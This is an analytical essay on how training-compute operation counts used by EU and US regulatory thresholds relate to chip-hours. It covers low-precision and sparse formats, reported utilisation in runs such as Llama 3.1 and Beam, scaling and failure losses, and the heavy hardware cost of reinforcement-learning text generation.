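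Nvidia expects a larger gain from the next generation. It projects that training a model of DeepSeek's design on 15 trillion tokens will take only a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200s. That matches the ratio of the two chips' peak 4-bit speeds almost exactly. But Rubin's memory is only 2.75 times as fast as the B200's, and its links to other chips are only twice as fast, so the projection assumes that neither will slow the arithmetic much.

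### A proposal to count 1-bit training at a discount

The JRC study's exception for 1-bit models, such as the experimental BitNet design, would replace 6PD with about 0.16PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The operation count for a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would then drop from 9 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues derive the factor from energy use. According to their source, 16-bit arithmetic for a model with 30 billion parameters takes 7.66 units of energy, 5.21 for multiplications and 2.45 for additions. The 1-bit version takes 0.20 units, 38.3 times less. Dividing 6 by 38.3 gives 0.16.

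The result of Erben and colleagues' formula is no longer a number of operations. If a parameter can only be +1 or −1, the chip can add or subtract the input instead of multiplying. That removes one of the two operations per parameter, so an accurate count would fall by about half, to 3PD. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations that the chip performs, which contradicts their own formula. The formula also conflicts with the Commission's rule that all operations count equally.

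The discount would also be too large for training. Their footnote calls the result an estimate of inference compute, the computing used to run a model after training, but starts from the training factor of 6. In training, BitNet keeps its gradients and a second copy of the parameters in wider formats. To work out how to change the parameters, the chip multiplies these gradients by the layer's inputs, neither of which is in a 1-bit format. This step alone takes 2PD ordinary operations, more than 12 times the proposed total.

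The factor is uncertain even as a measure of energy. The JRC study cites energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times for BitNet, and the lower figure would give 0.68PD, more than four times the result of the study's recommended formula. An energy ratio is also a poor guide to chip-hours. Nvidia's specifications for the B200, B300 and Rubin list no format narrower than 4 bits, so a developer would have to run 1-bit training in a wider format and occupy the chips for much longer than the factor implies.

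If lower energy use justified counting 1-bit operations for less, it would also justify a smaller reduction for 8-bit and 4-bit operations. American export controls on chips weight operations by their number of bits, but doing the same here would change the unit the thresholds use. As long as 1-bit training remains experimental, regulators can leave out the exception for it.

### Sparsity on the datasheet

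Many advertised peak speeds assume structured sparsity, which doubles the H100's 16-bit figure to 1,979 TFLOP/s. Structured sparsity requires two of every four neighbouring parameters to be zero. The chip skips multiplications by those zeros, but manufacturers still count them in the advertised speed.

Sparsity doesn't always double the listed peak. For 4-bit numbers on the B300, Nvidia lists 18,000 TFLOP/s with sparsity and 13,500 without, a gain of a third. For Rubin, it lists 50,000 for running a trained model and 35,000 for training, and only the first figure includes sparsity. AMD lists no sparse peak for 4-bit numbers on the MI355X. Comparisons between chips can mix peaks with and without sparsity. For example, Nvidia projects that Rubin will generate ten times as much text as the B200, assuming sparsity on Rubin but not on the B200.

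Erben and colleagues want developers to count only operations on non-zero parameters. This keeps the total roughly proportional to chip time, since zeroing half a model's parameters would roughly halve both. But for the hardware-based method, they also tell developers to use the chip's peak for sparse operation. A developer who took this to mean the advertised sparse peak would count the skipped multiplications, so the peak without sparsity is the right one here too.

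### Chips with large on-chip memory

Ridge points are hard to compare between chips that keep their data in different places. Groq's accelerator has no separate main memory. It stores everything in 230 megabytes of fast on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 80 terabytes per second, according to Patel and Singh. Its 16-bit peak is 188 TFLOP/s, so its ridge point is about 2.4 FLOP per byte. The WSE-3 from Cerebras, which takes up a whole silicon wafer, has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. Its ridge point is about 6 FLOP per byte, but this is based on a peak with sparsity, the only peak Cerebras publishes.

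The operation count would be a much better guide to runtime for work that fits on such a chip. In an earlier example, 1 percent of the operations had an intensity of 1 and lengthened a run on H100s from 5.9 days to 23 days. On a chip with a ridge point of 6, the same operations would make the run only about 5 percent longer.

Large models do not fit in on-chip memory, however. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the parameter, its gradient and the running averages that the software uses to update it. The WSE-3 could hold this for fewer than three billion parameters. For larger models, Cerebras adds an external memory of up to 1.2 petabytes, and the relevant bandwidth is the much lower one between this memory and the wafer. Groq instead spreads a model over many chips. Running a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 576 chips in nine racks, so the slow step becomes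 moving data between chips.

The datasheet bandwidth figures for these designs are therefore comparable to those of a GPU's caches, which are also far faster than its main memory. Groq's 80 terabytes per second and the H100's 3.35 are bandwidths for different levels of memory, so comparing them directly would be misleading.

Chip-hours have the same problem. A WSE-3 has an area of 46,225 square millimetres, 57 times that of an H100, and its advertised peak speed is 63 times as high. At equal utilisation, a run of 10^25 operations would take 1/63 as many chip-hours on a WSE-3 as on an H100, mostly because Cerebras doesn't cut the wafer into separate chips.

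## How closely do operation counts match chip-hours in large training runs?

For a given chip and number format, a training run's chip-hours per operation depend only on utilisation. Published utilisation figures for whole runs range from about 18 to 56 percent, so two runs with the same operation count can differ in chip-hours by a factor of three.

### Two estimates for 23 models

Erben and colleagues compared two estimates of the total operations used to train each of 23 models, one based on parameters and tokens and the other on chips and hours. The models came from the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on AI training, and their developers had published enough information for both estimates. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A regression of one on the other had an R² of 0.897, which means that one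 estimate accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the other.

A high R² is easy to get when the models differ greatly in size. If the totals have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.897 leaves a typical error of a factor of 2.1, which rises to 4.4 if the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude.

For at least one model, the two estimates seem to have differed by much more than the average factor of 1.4. If each ratio is the larger estimate divided by the smaller, as a footnote in the study suggests, no ratio can be below 1. An average of 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68 then requires at least one ratio of about 2.5 or more. The study cites earlier work that found the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, so this sample seems to contain an exception.

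The meaning of the ratio depends on where the utilisation figure came from. If the developer calculated MFU from 6PD, the two estimates agree by construction. If the developer reported HFU and used full recomputation, they differ by a third even when every figure is right. If someone assumed a typical utilisation, the ratio measures the error in that assumption, which is the case that matters to an outsider inferring chip-hours. The 23 models may include all three cases. If half of them had a ratio of 1 because their MFU was calculated from 6PD, the other half would have to average 1.8.

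The sample also includes only developers who publish, and a company whose chips ran at 15 percent of their peak speed has little reason to report it. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the two methods agree within about a factor of two for well-documented models, but weaker evidence about the models the thresholds are meant to cover.

### Reported utilisation

Utilisation figures for individual runs are more informative, as long as it is clear what they count and which peak they refer to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on Nvidia's B300. The main stage of training had an MFU of 21 percent in normal operation, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports a total of 9.06 × 10^21 operations and 5,682 chip-hours for five small Romanian language models trained on four H100s, which works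 out to 45 percent utilisation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports 56 percent on 128 H100s.

The older figures in the table come from the developers' own papers. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is the one calculated from 6PD in the previous section. All percentages are MFU relative to the 16-bit peak without sparsity.

| Model | Year | Chips | MFU | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Achieved (TFLOP/s per chip) |
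|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, main stage | 2026 | B300 | 21%, or 18% with restarts | 2,250 | 473, or 405 with restarts |
| Neurograf, five models | 2026 | 4 H100 | 45% | 990 | 443 |
| Models in *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | 128 H100 | 56% | 989 | 558 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 35% | 989 | 343 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% | 989 | 376–425 |
| Google's PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% | 275 | 127 |

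Google also reported an HFU of 58 percent for PaLM, which includes the part of the forward pass that its chips repeated. Listing this figure in a table of MFUs would make PaLM look like the most efficient run.

The choice of peak can matter just as much. In *Deep Ignorance*, the same 558 TFLOP/s is 56 percent of the H100's datasheet peak but 70 percent of 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication the chip can do in practice. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak and notes that the figure can therefore exceed 100 percent. On a B200, whose 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak, a program running at 30 percent of the 4-bit peak would be at 120 percent of the 16-bit peak.

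Most of the figures fit the JRC study's range of 20 to 60 percent, which comes from work dating to 2022. The exception is Beam, whose main stage falls just below the range when restarts are included and whose later stages fall far below it. The percentages also don't show how little Beam gained from newer chips. Its B300s achieved 405 TFLOP/s over the main stage, only about 18 percent more than DeepSeek's H800s, although the B300s' 16-bit peak is 2.3 times as high.

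Published runs are probably more efficient than ordinary ones. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that training jobs on several large clusters inside Nvidia averaged an MFU of about 20 percent over two weeks, below the 35 to 50 percent they consider healthy. Their average covers jobs of all kinds, so a company's largest run would probably do better, because its engineers spend the most effort on it.

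Some reported figures are also wrong. One job, which trained a mixture-of-experts model similar to DeepSeek's on 288 GPUs, had a reported MFU of 54 percent and looked like one of the best on the clusters. When Pedersen and colleagues checked the chips' performance counters, they found 26 percent. The training software used an operation formula that did not fit the model's design, and its total was about three times the correct one. Correcting for that would put the MFU at about 18 percent. The counters would show a higher figure if the chips also did work that MFU leaves out, such as recomputation. Comparing the Commission's two estimates would not have revealed the error, because the faulty formula would have inflated both by the same factor.

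Pedersen and colleagues propose a measure that needs no formula. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which a chip's matrix units are active by the ratio of its clock rate to the maximum. In tests on single matrix multiplications, the result was within two percentage points of the true utilisation after a correction for padding. Across 608 training jobs on H100s, its correlation with the MFU that the software reported was only 0.78, so the measure accounts for about 60 percent of the variation in reported MFU. Some of the rest comes from recomputation, which only the new measure includes, and some from errors like the one above.

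### Llama 3.1 405B in chip-hours

Meta published both a chip-hour figure and enough detail to count the operations for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes it a good test. The model card lists about 30.8 million H100-hours. With 3.8 × 10^25 operations from 6PD, the average speed was:

3.8 × 10^25 / (30.8 × 10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 343 TFLOP/s per chip

That is 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, below the MFU of 38 to 43 percent that Meta reported. Part of the gap comes from the operation count. The detailed calculation, which includes attention, gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations and raises the average to 37 percent. Meta's MFU probably includes attention too, so 37 percent is the fairer comparison.

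The rest of the gap arises because engineers usually measure MFU while training is running smoothly, whereas chip-hours also include time spent starting up, saving the model's state, recovering from failures and waiting for repairs. Chip-hours may also include later stages of training. If Llama 3.1 averaged 40.5 percent MFU during normal training, the middle of Meta's range, about 9 percent of its chip-hours went to something else.

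An outsider who knew only the operation count, the chip and the format could have assumed 40 percent utilization and predicted 26.7 million chip-hours. The actual figure was 15 percent higher. The prediction was close because actual utilization happened to be near 40 percent. The JRC's full range of 20 to 60 percent would have given predictions from 18 to 53 million. For Beam, assuming 40 percent would have predicted less than half of the actual chip-hours.

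### Adding more chips

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough measurements of how utilisation changes with cluster size. The team trained models based on Llama 2 on up to 2,048 H100s. In one experiment, each chip held a share of a seven-billion-parameter model and processed two texts of 4,096 tokens per step. Each chip therefore had to collect the missing parameters from the other chips before processing a layer, as well as exchange gradients.

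In runs with up to about 128 chips, the chips exchanged most of their data while calculating. In larger runs, they increasingly had to wait for data. From 128 to 2,048 chips, the speed per chip fell by 37 percent, so the same number of operations took 59 percent more chip-hours.

Fernandez and colleagues found that an exchange takes longer when more chips take part, whereas the network example in the third section assumed a constant time. In the method they used, the data travel around the chips in a ring, so each added chip adds steps. The arithmetic per chip stayed the same, so at some point the exchange took longer than the arithmetic running alongside it, and the chips had to wait.

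Utilisation drops faster if a developer adds chips without increasing the workload. With a fixed batch of 32 texts, going from 16 chips to 256 reduced MFU from 40 percent to less than 15 percent, even though the researchers chose the best way of dividing the work each time. The model therefore trained at most six times as fast on sixteen times as many chips, and each operation took at least 2.7 times as much chip time. In runs with 512 to 2,048 chips and models of up to 70 billion parameters, MFU fell by more than 30 percent as the researchers added chips.

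The number of chips alone predicts utilisation poorly, though. PaLM reached 46 percent on 6,144 chips, and Llama 3.1 reached about 40 percent on up to 16,384. Developers of large models combine several ways of dividing the work, which shrinks the groups of chips that have to exchange parameters. When Fernandez and colleagues also split individual matrices among a few neighbouring chips, their 2,048-chip run became 53 percent faster. If that speedup is relative to the run that had lost 37 percent, it makes up for nearly all of the loss.

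Faster chips make it harder to hide the time spent exchanging data behind computation. With the best division of work for each type of chip, model FLOPs utilisation was 60 percent on A100s and 41 percent on H100s. The H100's memory and its links to neighbouring chips are only about 50 percent faster than the A100's, a smaller increase than in its peak computing speed. The H100s still ran about 2.2 times as fast overall. An outsider who applies an older chip's utilisation figure to a run on a newer chip will therefore tend to underestimate the run's chip-hours.

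The benefit of a larger model is limited because more parameters also mean more data to exchange. In the same tests, utilisation fell as the models grew from one billion to 70 billion parameters. The Neurograf models show both effects on a small scale, with utilisation highest in the middle of their size range. Fixed overheads, such as starting programs and synchronising the chips, took up much of the time for the smallest models, and utilisation fell again for the largest, with six billion parameters.

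The location of the chips can also affect how long a run takes. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a run on 512 GPUs can take two to three times as long if its servers are scattered randomly across a cluster, because their traffic congests the network. The guide presents this as a rule of thumb for engineers, not an experimental result.

### Pipelines, experts and long texts

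When a model is too large for a few chips, developers often put its first layers on one group of chips, the next layers on another, and so on. This is called a pipeline. The second group can't start until the first has passed on its results, so the developer cuts each batch into smaller pieces and sends them through one after another. With p groups and m pieces, and equal times for each piece, a batch takes m + p − 1 steps, and each group works during only m of them. The share of time that the chips are idle is therefore:

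(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With four groups of chips and the batch cut into 16 pieces, the chips spend 16 percent of their time waiting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the usual loss with four groups at 15 to 25 percent, which corresponds to 9 to 17 pieces. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces the waiting, but if the pieces are very small, memory bandwidth limits the speed of the matrix multiplications.

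Finishing sooner with a pipeline also uses more chip-hours. Suppose a developer has 16 groups of chips and splits each batch into 64 pieces, so the chips are idle 19 percent of the time. If it doubles its chips by adding a second copy of the pipeline and keeps the batch the same size, each copy gets 32 pieces and the idle share rises to 32 percent. More elaborate schedules reduce this idle time, but neither the idle time nor the schedule changes the operation count.

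In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips exchange tokens and also wait for whichever expert receives the most. If each expert has its own chip and the busiest gets 30 percent more tokens than the average, a chip with an average load spends almost a quarter of that step waiting. Developers usually prevent this by steering tokens towards less popular experts. Beam's developers did so in the main stage but stopped in the next one, because forced balance can keep experts from specialising and make the model worse. Stopping may have slowed training, but the operation count would be the same either way.

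The two mixture-of-experts models in the table, Beam and DeepSeek-V3, have the lowest MFU. Two models are too few to prove that the design is responsible, and Beam ran on much faster chips, which may also have lowered its MFU. But the reasons this design can lower MFU are well understood, and a regulator who assumes 40 percent MFU for such a model will probably underestimate its chip-hours.

Longer texts can raise or lower utilisation. In tests by Fernandez and colleagues, they raised it because each chip had more arithmetic to do for the same exchange of parameters. This works only while a text and its intermediate results fit into the available memory. Developers have to split much longer texts among several chips, which can lower utilisation because the chips must exchange data to calculate attention.

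The effect can be large, as in Beam's later stages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an MFU of 21 percent for the main stage, where texts were 16,000 tokens long, 13.7 percent for a stage with texts of about 32,000 tokens, and 7.7 percent for one with 512,000. The later stages kept whole documents together and filled the gaps with padding, which may also have slowed training somewhat.

These two stages used 850 billion and 100 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, they would have taken as much chip time as 1.6 trillion tokens in the main stage, and attention would add to that. The 6PD formula counts them the same as 950 billion main-stage tokens.

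### Failures and restarts

In most large runs, all the chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single broken chip can stop the whole cluster. The developer replaces it, loads the last saved state of the model and repeats the work done since then. On average, each failure delays the run by half the interval between saves, plus the time to restart.

During the training of Llama 3.1, GPUs failed about every three hours. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by 1 percent, which would mean less than two minutes lost per failure. If each failure cost ten minutes instead, the loss would be between 5 and 6 percent. Beam lost more, because slow periods after restarts cut its utilisation from 21 to 18 percent, adding about 17 percent to its chip-hours.

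Failures become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues. If each failure wasted ten minutes, the cluster would lose a third of its time. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because a developer with a cluster that large has a strong incentive to save the model's state more often and keep spare servers running. The 6PD formula omits this loss because it counts each training token once, even if the chips had to process it again after a crash.

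### The limit near 10^28 operations

Good engineering has kept utilisation at around 40 percent in some runs with thousands of chips, but this may not be possible at every scale. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated the highest utilisation that H100s could achieve in a run of at most three months, however the work was divided among them. They found that this maximum starts to fall significantly at about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the American threshold. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Epoch AI's summary of the same research, gives a figure of 2 × 10^28.

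A larger run needs more chips to finish in time, but the batch can't grow at the same rate because, beyond a certain size, larger batches barely improve what the model learns per step. Each chip therefore gets a smaller slice of each matrix multiplication, and eventually moving the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

The calculation also gives a limit on training size that adding chips cannot raise. Every message between chips takes a minimum time, about 9 microseconds in Epoch AI's example. A model with 120 layers must wait for at least four messages per layer in each training step, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. A three-month run therefore has time for at most about 1.8 billion steps. With four million tokens per step and 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters,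 and training it takes about 2 × 10^31 operations.

No known run has come close enough to test either figure. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That estimate is at least a year old, since the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) used it in September 2025. Companies may have trained larger models since then without saying so. If training runs kept growing fivefold each year, as Epoch AI says they have since 2020, they would reach 2 × 10^28 operations a little over two years after Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the 1 to 5 gigawatt data centre campuses companies have discussed building by 2030 could supply enough electricity for runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 operations.

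The exact figure of 10^28 is unlikely to hold, because it depends on assumptions that are already changing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that specialised high-bandwidth connections between servers would raise it to about 10^30. Epoch AI reports that larger batches would raise it to about 3 × 10^30, and a study published just before its article found such batches to be practical. Faster arithmetic lowers the limit when memory and network speeds do not keep pace, which is why the H100's limit is lower than the A100's. Narrower number formats could have a similar effect on newer chips.

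The underlying argument still seems right. Its authors consider their model optimistic because it leaves out some of the data movement in attention. However, the limit hardly matters for the current thresholds. A run of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is so far below it that low utilisation must have other causes, such as a small batch, an unusual model design or poor software. If legislators set a threshold near 10^28, they could no longer assume that ten times as many operations take about ten times as many chip-hours.

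### Runs close to a threshold

Among the runs in the table with a known chip count above a thousand, MFU differs by a factor of only 1.3. Including Beam with its restarts raises this to 2.6, and the JRC's range of 20 to 60 percent spans a factor of three. With that threefold range, a run at the American threshold would take between 3.3 and 30 times as many chip-hours as one at the European threshold on the same chip and in the same format.

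Ranking training runs by operation count can give a different order from ranking them by chip-hours when their operation counts are within a factor of three of each other. Suppose one developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 8 × 10^24 operations on H100s at 20 percent utilisation. The run takes 11.2 million chip-hours and stays below the EU threshold. Another developer trains a conventional model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, also on H100s, at 60 percent utilisation. This run exceeds the threshold but takes 5.6 million chip-hours, half as many as the first.

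## What changes when training includes large amounts of text generation?

In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, a chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. When a model writes text, it has to finish each token before starting the next. Most of the chip's arithmetic units then sit idle unless the chip works on hundreds of texts at once. Developers now have their models write a great deal of text during training, and generating it takes many more chip-hours per operation than pre-training.

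### Why models write text during training

Much of this text comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a bug in a program, and a checking program or another model scores the attempt, which is called a rollout. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop of generating, scoring and updating. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to each task, and the update makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, although generating them took as many operations as generating any other group. Each update changes the model, so it then has to write new answers.

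Models also generate synthetic data for later training. For example, before Beam's reinforcement learning, an earlier version of the model generated solutions to some of the tasks, and the developers trained Beam on the solutions that passed their filters.

Beam provides the best public evidence of how large this part of training has become. Pre-training used 6,144 Nvidia B300s for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 of the same chips over four weeks, or up to 7.1 million chip-hours, more than twice the pre-training total. At full capacity, 8,576 of the chips generated text and 1,920 updated the model.

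*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports an even more lopsided split for two small models. The main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all other stages combined. But the project started from existing models, so the 327 chip-hours don't include the original pre-training.

The evidence about the largest developers is weaker. Kourabi and Patel (2026), two industry analysts, write that AI labs are focused on scaling up computing for reinforcement learning, but this is their judgement, not a measurement. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, says that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pre-training the underlying model. "Compute" here could mean operations or chip-hours, which can give very different shares for text generation.

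### One token at a time

The operational intensity of generation is easy to derive. Suppose a model with P parameters is writing b texts at once. To add one token to each text, the chip performs about 2Pb operations. It has to read every parameter from memory once, which is 2P bytes in a 16-bit format. The intensity is therefore:

2Pb / 2P = b FLOP per byte

An H100 can perform about 295 floating-point operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it has to generate about 295 texts at once to keep its arithmetic units busy.

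Meta's Llama 3 8B has eight billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read them, and it must read them each time it adds a token to the texts it is generating. If it generates one text at a time, it produces about 209 tokens per second and uses 0.3 percent of its peak throughput. If it generates 32 at once, it produces about 6,700 tokens per second and uses 11 percent. The operation count per token is the same, but each token takes 32 times as much chip time when the H100 generates only one text.

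The chip still needs 295 texts if the developer uses 8-bit numbers throughout. It needs only about 148 if the developer stores the parameters in 8 bits and converts them to 16 bits for the arithmetic, and about 74 with 4-bit storage.

### The key-value cache

These figures leave out attention. To avoid recalculating all the earlier tokens for each new one, the chip stores two lists of numbers for each of them in every layer, called keys and values. Patel and Singh give the size of this key-value cache in a 16-bit format as:

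bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, so every token adds 131 kilobytes to the key-value cache at 16-bit precision. A text of 4,096 tokens takes up 537 megabytes.

All the texts in a batch share the parameters, but each has its own cache, which the chip must read again for every new token, so a larger batch means more traffic. The memory the caches take up also limits how many texts fit on the chip. The table shows the limits for Llama 3 8B on one H100, assuming the caches fill all the memory left free by the parameters and the chip runs at its roofline speed.

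| Tokens so far in each text | Cache per text | Texts that fit | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 67 MB | 953 | 45% |
| 4,096 | 537 MB | 119 | 9% |
| 16,384 | 2.1 GB | 29 | 3% |
| 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 3 | 1% |

More memory would hardly help with the longer texts. In this model, four attention heads share each set of keys and values, so the chip does only about 4 operations for each byte of cache it reads, however many texts it processes at once. At 4,096 tokens per text, the H100 could not exceed about 10 percent of its peak, even with an unlimited batch.

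The cache grows as the model writes, so it holds an average of about 8,200 tokens over an answer that ends at 16,384. The chip can work fairly efficiently early in the answer, but each further token takes longer.

### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, the texts in a large batch together use nearly all the experts. The chips then have to read all the parameters while doing arithmetic only for the active ones. Ignoring the cache, the intensity falls to:

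b × active parameters / total parameters

Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, so it needs a batch about 21 times as large as a model that uses all its parameters would need. On B300s, which have a ridge point of 290 FLOP per byte in the 16-bit format, that is about 6,200 texts.

Beam's reinforcement learning system ran up to 110,000 rollouts at once, or about 13 for each chip that generated text. If the 72 chips in a server rack share one copy of the model, they work on about 920 rollouts together. The intensity is then 43 FLOP per byte, 15 percent of what the chips need to reach their peak. The actual intensity during text generation was probably lower, because the caches add traffic and some rollouts were waiting for a program to finish.

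### 7 million or 28 million chip-hours

A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilisation of the chip's 16-bit peak, and 28 million at 10 percent. On 20,000 chips, the run would take about two weeks at the higher utilisation and two months at the lower, though its legal operation count is the same in both cases.

Real projects combine pre-training with reinforcement learning. If a developer does 8 × 10^24 operations of pre-training at 40 percent utilisation and 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning at 10 percent, each stage takes 5.6 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning then accounts for a fifth of the operations but half of the hardware use.

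The 10 percent is only an example, and estimates vary widely. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume an MFU of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning. Their appendix instead uses 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning, and neither reinforcement learning range comes from measurements. At 5 to 20 percent, 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would take between 1.4 and 5.6 million GPU-hours on H100s or H800s, compared with between 2.8 and 28 million at 1 to 10 percent.

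### How much time generation takes

Measurements of time are easier to find than measurements of utilisation. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that generation takes 60 to 80 percent of the time spent on reinforcement learning, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) reports 70 to 80 percent. Neither figure includes pre-training.

Generation takes a larger share of training time when answers are longer. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 84 percent of the time for a model learning to code and 91 percent for one learning maths. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, it took over 95 percent. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49 percent on a workload with shorter answers and 58 percent on a version with longer reasoning.

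In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81 percent of a typical training step for the model with 8 billion parameters and 87 percent for the mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. If the model trains once on each token it writes, generation accounts for two of every eight operations per parameter, or 25 percent. By this rough estimate, each operation in generation took about 13 times as long as one in the rest of the step for the smaller model, and about 19 times as long for the larger one. If the rest of the step ran at 40 percent utilisation, generation ran at about 3 percent for the smaller model and 2 percent for the larger one.

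The share of time spent on generation depends heavily on the workload. In an earlier and shorter stage of the same project, generation took 37 percent of the time for the smaller model and 23 percent for the larger one. Weight updates took 41 percent of the larger model's time.

Published utilisation figures for reinforcement learning often leave out generation. *Planner-R1* (2025) says that the MFU reported by VERL, a reinforcement learning framework, covers only the updates to the model. *ThunderSync* (2026) includes the time spent waiting for rollouts in its MFU, but excludes the operations and chips used to generate them. If Beam's developers used *ThunderSync*'s definition, their figure would cover only 18 percent of their chips.

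Generating text during training can distort the Commission's hardware-based estimate. Suppose 2,000 chips update a model at 30 percent utilisation while 8,000 chips of the same type generate text at 5 percent. Average utilisation is 10 percent. A developer who multiplied the peak throughput of all 10,000 chips by the 30 percent in its training log would report three times the true total.

### Waiting for the longest answer

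Low operational intensity explains only part of the lost time. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the update cannot start until the model has finished every answer in the batch, and answers differ greatly in length. *CTRL* (2026) describes a model whose reasoning answers had a median length of 8,519 tokens, while at least a tenth reached the limit of about 16,000. As the shorter answers finish, the batch shrinks, which lowers the operational intensity and eventually leaves many chips idle.

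In a typical setup described in *BatchGen*, 16 chips start with 16 answers each. The last few answers take up 30 to 80 percent of the generation time, during which at most one answer is unfinished for every two chips. In the *History Rhymes* measurements, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half of all GPU time on one workload.

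Adding chips does little to speed up the longest answer, because the model still has to generate it one token at a time. In the same paper, doubling the number of chips used for generation made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If this required doubling the whole cluster, the run would take 54 to 67 percent more chip-hours for the same number of operations.

Tasks that involve software tools vary even more in how long they take. Half of Beam's rollouts finished within about 12 minutes, but 2 percent took longer than an hour. In about one in five training steps, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. The chips may also have to wait for the tools. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) raised generation from 147 to 410 tokens per second by letting some rollouts continue while others waited for their software environment to start.

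### Generating and updating at the same time

Developers can avoid much of the waiting with asynchronous training. As *Miles v0.1* (2026) explains, one group of chips generates text continuously while another updates the model with whatever answers are ready, so a slow answer doesn't hold up the others.

*MOLT* (2026) compared alternating between text generation and model updates with overlapping them, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 16 GPUs, 12,000 updates took 164.77 hours when the two alternated and 68.55 hours when they overlapped, or about 2,640 and 1,100 chip-hours. Halfway through, the two versions had almost the same average accuracy on five maths tests, 48.91 and 48.80 percent. If their answers were of similar length, their operation counts were similar too, so better scheduling alone cut hardware use per operation by more than half.

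A drawback of asynchronous training is that the model learns partly from answers that older versions of it wrote. Beam's training tokens were on average five versions old. Running more rollouts at once would fill the batches better but can make the answers even older, which limits how many rollouts developers can run at once.

Narrower number formats also help, though the gains can be small. *BatchGen* switched the last unfinished answers to 8-bit numbers and divided the work on them among the idle chips, which cut generation time by 5 to 10 percent. Since generation took 60 to 80 percent of total training time, the total fell by about 3 to 8 percent.

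### What the EU total includes

Generating unpublished training data counts toward the EU total, but only at 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens on H100s at 5 percent utilisation and then trains on them once at 40 percent:

| | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tokens | 2 × 10^23 | 1.12 million |
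| Training on them | 6 × 10^23 | 0.42 million |

Generating the tokens accounts for 25 percent of the operations but 73 percent of the chip-hours. If the developer published the data, it could leave the first row out of its total, even though the chip-hours used would be the same.

A provider also needs to count the input tokens its model processes. Beam's rollouts often consisted of many turns, with the model reading new tool output before writing again. For much of the campaign, the model processed more fresh input tokens than it generated, partly because the software recalculated a rollout's earlier text after each parameter update. Multiplying only the generated tokens by 2P would therefore miss more than half of the forward-pass compute in that period. The Commission exempts recomputation that saves memory, but Beam's software repeats this work because the parameters have changed, so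 it probably counts.

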